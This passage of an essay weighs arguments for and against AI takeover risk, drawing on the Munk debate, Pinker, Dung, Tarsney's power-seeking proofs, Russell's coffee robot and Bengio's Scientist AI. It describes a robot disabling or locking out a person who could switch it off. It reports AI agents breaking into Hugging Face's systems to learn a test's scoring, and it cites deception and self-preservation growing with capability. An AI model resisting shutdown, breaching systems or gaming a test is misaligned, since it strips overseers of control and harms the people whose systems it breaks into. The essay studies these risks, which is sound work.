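LeCun also suggested that if machines became clever enough to defeat human attempts at setting their objectives, people could build equally clever machines to set the objectives instead. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images, such as faces, and another judges whether they look real. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a judge that never changes ends up producing the same thing repeatedly. He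 saw this as a research problem that people might well solve, but he understood why it worried others.

### Pinker's two claims about intelligence

Pinker relies partly on a different idea, that a truly intelligent machine would have the good sense not to do harm. He considers an AI that is given the goal of maintaining the water level behind a dam and floods a town because it doesn't care about the people there. Pinker calls such scenarios self-refuting because, he argues, they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains yet stupid enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He writes that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", and so is the ability to work out what a speaker means.

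In the same essay, he writes that goals are extraneous to intelligence. If so, the machine at the dam need not have misunderstood anything. Suppose that after heavy rain, opening the gates fully would keep the water at exactly the right level but flood the town, while opening them halfway would keep the town dry but leave the water a metre too high. If the machine's goals give no weight to the town, it has no conflict to resolve. It may know that its operators would be horrified, but opening the gates fully is still the best way to reach its goal.

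A charitable reader can reconcile the two claims. Pinker may assume that engineers will have given the machine several goals, including the safety of people downstream, and mean only that a clever machine will be good at balancing them. Or he may assume that its goal is to do what its operators mean, in which case better understanding would bring better behaviour. His account of purpose fits either reading. He explains purpose as control guided by the difference between the current state of the world and a goal state, which is roughly how a thermostat works once someone has set the temperature.

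Pinker is then consistent, but the town is safe because engineers gave the machine the right goals. His argument still has some force against one old picture of AI as a genie that grants wishes literally. Language models usually work out what people mean by an instruction, and nobody has to tell them that dam operators want the town dry. But a model can understand an instruction and still exceed its limits, as the case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests.

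The argument therefore rests mostly on Pinker's confidence in engineering. He reports that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their highs in the last century, because governments and engineers used accident statistics to improve regulations and designs. This impressive record comes from learning from accidents that left many people alive and in control, so it is better evidence about ordinary AI failures than about a takeover.

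### Knowing what is wrong and caring about it

Mitchell can appeal to a machine's common sense without contradicting herself, because she doesn't think intelligence and values are separate. On her view, a generally intelligent machine would have common sense, which would keep it from pursuing a goal in ways that harm everyone.

Byrnes replies in *Munk AI debate* that "common sense" covers both knowledge of facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and a sense of what one ought to do, such as not murdering a friend to take his belongings. High-functioning sociopaths are good at the facts and know the moral norms, but the norms don't motivate them. Byrnes expects the same of AI unless researchers make a specific effort to prevent it and have new technical ideas.

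The philosopher Leonard Dung gives a similar reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). A superintelligence might answer moral questions better than anyone but still not care what it ought to do. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it also has no reason to adopt a better goal, because it would then probably make fewer paperclips.

People do sometimes reconsider their final goals, so Dung has to explain why a machine wouldn't. He suggests comparing a machine's final goal to a basic biological drive, since nobody revises the goal of breathing or eating. This is roughly right, since even hunger strikers presumably still feel hungry. He also suggests that training may fix the goals of AI systems by a process independent of their reasoning, even if human goals develop differently.

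The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Dung discusses, could offer Mitchell more support. Railton hypothesizes that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. If so, engineers could not easily remove the moral part from a highly intelligent system without damaging the rest. Railton cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. Dung replies that moral reasoning may come with intelligence while moral motivation does not, but this may not fully answer Railton. If responding to moral considerations includes being moved by them, his hypothesis is an empirical claim about how minds learn, and a distinction between understanding and motivation can't refute it. The hypothesis would make the likelihood reading of the orthogonality thesis less plausible. As Dung notes, it doesn't affect the possibility reading, because Railton doesn't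 claim that every superintelligence must be moral.

A bolder argument, which Dung takes from Olle Häggström, tries to show this from three premises: there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence would be able to know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. The last premise is a strong form of moral internalism. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. At most about 41 per cent can hold both views, and the true share is probably well below that, because people who believe in objective moral truths seem more likely to reject internalism.

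Dung's objection doesn't require internalism to be false. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips. A strong internalist would conclude that the machine hadn't made a sincere moral judgement, perhaps because it used "wrong" without fully meaning it. That conclusion concerns how to describe the machine, and, as Dung says, it "is not comforting". The same answer applies to Müller and Cannon's question of whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation.

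Dung argues that engineers can train a system to excel at maximizing almost any reward function, provided rewards are not too rare, but he leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. He also treats the reward function as determining a system's final goal, at least in a loose sense of "goal". The CoinRun agents are a counterexample, since they ran past the coin that had earned them their rewards. But if anything, their behavior makes it harder to count on a capable system ending up with decent goals.

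### Two skeptics with different premises

In the 2023 Munk debate, LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark supported it. Byrnes agrees with Bengio and Tegmark, and his account suggests that LeCun's and Mitchell's views don't fit together well.

LeCun thought that human-level AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, through research like his, and that it would pose no existential threat because people would solve the safety problem. Mitchell thought that LeCun's research programme would fail too, and that nothing capable of posing such a threat would arrive in the foreseeable future. Byrnes compares LeCun's position to saying that fire is no great danger to a city because it has a fire department, which may be true for a visitor but is not something the fire chief should believe.

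LeCun and Mitchell can't both be right about whether objectives can be separated from the rest of a mind. If they are inseparable, as Mitchell believes, LeCun's plan to write them into a separate module probably won't work. If LeCun can build his machine, Mitchell loses her reason for thinking dangerous AI is far away. Someone unsure which of them is right can still take some comfort from both, since either position would be a reason to expect no catastrophe. But evidence for one position tends to be evidence against the other, so the two positions don't provide independent support for that conclusion.

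Mitchell's claim about timing has also become harder to defend. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio writes that the ability of AI systems to act on their own is rising exponentially.

### Fetching the coffee

The skeptics' larger conclusion, that AI is unlikely to take over, requires more than the absence of a dominance drive. A machine without that drive might still seek power because power is useful. Russell's example is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Somebody might switch it off on the way, but it can press a button to disable that person first. Russell modeled this as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between situations by choosing actions whose outcomes have known probabilities and rewards.

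Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person will switch it off. The table adds locking the kitchen door, an option that Russell's model doesn't include.

| Robot's option | Score if only coffee counts | Score with a penalty of 10 for harming someone |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disable the person | 1 | −9 |
| Lock the door | 1 | 1 |

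If a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, it does better by disabling a person who might switch it off than by leaving them alone, however small that chance is. It needs no hatred or survival instinct to do this. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, and he is right about his model.

LeCun compared leaving out safeguards to building a car without brakes. The last column shows the effect of one safeguard, a penalty for harm. The penalty makes disabling the person a terrible choice, but the robot can still lock the door so that nobody can switch it off. An engineer who thought of this could add a penalty for locking doors. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to add them all, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough.

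Zador made a different objection, that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If disabling the person had a 20 per cent chance of ending in the robot's destruction, that option would score only 0.8, and the robot would leave the person alone. This is a good point about weak robots, but the risk of retaliation shrinks as a robot becomes more capable. Once the risk falls below 1 per cent, disabling the person again scores higher than leaving them alone, as in Russell's example. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

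LeCun also pointed out that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. That is true, and a good argument for giving machines tasks that end. It helps less with the tasks people would most like AI to do, such as running a business, because those have no end point.

He also thought that instrumental aims move agents much less strongly than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. But an orangutan that lives alone in a forest has little to gain from ruling other orangutans. How strongly an instrumental aim moves an agent depends on how much the agent's goal requires that aim. People have no instinct for passing driving tests, but some take the test six times because they want to drive.

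LeCun's specialised machines for stopping a rogue AI would act as a police force with authority only over AI. Bengio took Russell's worry to be that these machines would be armed and might have faulty goals of their own. Russell preferred to stop building machines that treat their objective as fixed and known. A robot unsure what people wanted would avoid interfering with things whose value was unclear to it, so it might leave the door unlocked. Bengio liked this approach, and it is compatible with everything LeCun and Zador believe about drives.

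### How many goals favour power?

Fetching coffee is only one goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks what an agent would do if nobody knew its goals. He represents the goals by a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, and assumes that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. To model ignorance, he draws the utility function at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance and rules out no pattern of preferences, though the probability of drawing one that values all outcomes equally is zero.

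Tarsney treats power as the range of results an agent could bring about. Suppose agents choose between a room with a coffee machine and a room with both a coffee machine and a kettle. Those that prefer tea choose the room with the kettle, while those that prefer coffee choose at random because either room suits them. If half of all agents prefer tea, three-quarters end up in the room with more options.

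Tarsney proves this pattern is general. If one situation offers every option that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the situation expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might roughly do, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually fits one of these descriptions, because an agent that still exists can generally choose to remain inactive, which is the only option a destroyed agent has, or do something else.

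Other philosophers are more doubtful that agents will seek power. Tarsney reports that Gallow (2024) accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think that seeking power is one of them. Gallow warns that people can define "power" so that it is trivially worth having, because an ability that requires no sacrifice is never a disadvantage. Thorstad (2024) examines earlier reinforcement learning theorems about power-seeking and concludes that they don't strongly support worries about catastrophe. Both argue that the case for expecting agents to seek power is weak, though neither claims to have shown that they won't.

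Tarsney agrees that real choices almost always involve a trade-off, and he proves that no measure of power can settle all of them. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent can either eliminate one, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should eliminate it, which gives an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome should make it more likely, which gives 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which option gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

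Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is an exception, because no agent could do better. An agent might take large risks to get close to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it values near-absolute power at 0.9 and a failed attempt at 0. If it values its present prospects at 0.3, it will try to seize power whenever the chance of failure is below two in three. If it values them at 0.85, the chance of failure must be below about one in eighteen. Zador's point about retaliation therefore matters most for agents that are already getting much of what they want, and in a world where nobody can come close to absolute power. Tarsney thinks that in such a world, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what AI agents will do.

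An agent's power also need not come at other people's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

### The Hugging Face incident

LeCun's further reply in 2019, that essentially no AI system was autonomous, no longer holds. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

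If METR is right, agents carried out a serious attack for a mundane reason, much like wanting to see a test's marking scheme. This fits Russell's argument better than the skeptics', because the explanation doesn't assume that the agents wanted to dominate anyone.

This incident is still limited evidence. Investigators have to infer motives from what the agents did and wrote, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so they were already looking for weaknesses to exploit. They may have wanted to understand the scoring as a means to a high score, or followed a habit from training that served no further goal. One incident also can't show that agents with most goals would behave this way.

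### A machine that only predicts

Skeptics could avoid the problem of the coffee robot by recommending machines without goals, such as one that works like Hawkins's map. The most developed proposal of this kind comes from Bengio, who is not a skeptic about the danger.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) says he wants to completely separate goals from understanding of the world in a system he calls Scientist AI. He compares the system to the laws of physics, which have no preference about what happens to anyone. A very good simulator of those laws would be trustworthy for the same reason. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes the proposed systems as having no intentions, goals or drives for self-preservation.

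Language models learn from text in which facts, mistakes and lies all look alike. Part of Bengio's method is to rewrite this training data so that verified facts have a different form from claims that somebody made. Users could then ask what the system itself believed, not just what a person would be likely to say. Bengio expects that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that the new research has changed Bengio's outlook on AI safety "by a big margin".

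In February 2026, after Bengio had recommended AI without goals at a summit in Delhi, LeCun disagreed in a post that *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. He doubted that any system could do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that large language models are unsafe, but he thought this was because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people whose text they learned from. He recommended the opposite approach, his own objective-driven design.

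Bengio and LeCun have almost exchanged positions. Bengio fears a takeover and wants to build intelligence without motives, which is what Hawkins found reassuring, while LeCun doesn't fear one but insists that useful machines must have motives.

LeCun's objection depends on what "objective" means. Engineers need an objective to train a predictor, such as reducing its errors, but the finished predictor need not prefer one state of the world to another. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Bengio in 2026, gave the example of a weather forecasting model, which doesn't care what the weather is. The model is still useful, because people who do care can use its forecasts to decide whether to take an umbrella. LeCun's objection is stronger for machines that have to act, since a robot that was indifferent between all outcomes would have no reason to fetch anything. Byrnes's doubt about whether a system can learn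 to think well without rewards also applies to Bengio's predictor, at least for hard problems.

Even a perfect predictor could be dangerous to consult. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* points out that if someone asked how to cure cancer, the predictor's answer could include building an AI agent to do the work. Users could ask how likely each step was to cause harm, but an honest answer would help only if they asked for it and heeded it.

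Bengio's proposal goes beyond prediction. In the interview for 80,000 Hours, he said that developers could use the predictor as a foundation for building an agent, with the same mathematics keeping it honest. He conceded to Wiblin that he could have explained this better, because he had concentrated on the part without goals. There is also commercial pressure to build agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a paper by Bengio and colleagues, observes that the leading AI companies are increasingly focused on general-purpose agents.

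The reversal argument applies in nearly its purest form once somebody adds a goal to a predictor. A model with no preferences about outcomes is as useful for poisoning a reservoir as for cleaning one, unless its builders make it refuse. Skeptics who fall back on machines without goals may have found a safer way to build AI, but such machines are also an ideal starting point for combining intelligence with any goal.

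### Why harmful goals need not be likely

People who fear a takeover can't get their conclusion from orthogonality either. They need to show that capable systems will probably have harmful goals, and the thesis implies only that intelligence doesn't rule out such goals.

Tarsney's random agents don't fill this gap. He draws goals at random to represent ignorance, and says he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random. Not knowing what goals a system will have doesn't make those goals random. Developers choose training data, reward some behaviour and discard systems that fail their tests. Even if they do this badly, the result won't be a random draw from all possible goals.

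Dung concludes that the risk of catastrophe is significant if superintelligence is likely to arrive and if giving it harmless goals proves very difficult, but he calls both of these strong assumptions. Tarsney finds it unclear whether developers will find it very hard to reliably remove undesirable tendencies. He cites Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), who argue that agents built on language models are easier to align than agents trained by reinforcement learning, and so less risky. Bengio, however, reports that deception and self-preservation become more frequent as AI systems get better at reasoning and planning.

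Tarsney remarks that an even chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But the chance depends on how developers train such agents and how well they can check the results, and the orthogonality thesis is compatible with a chance of one in two or one in a thousand.
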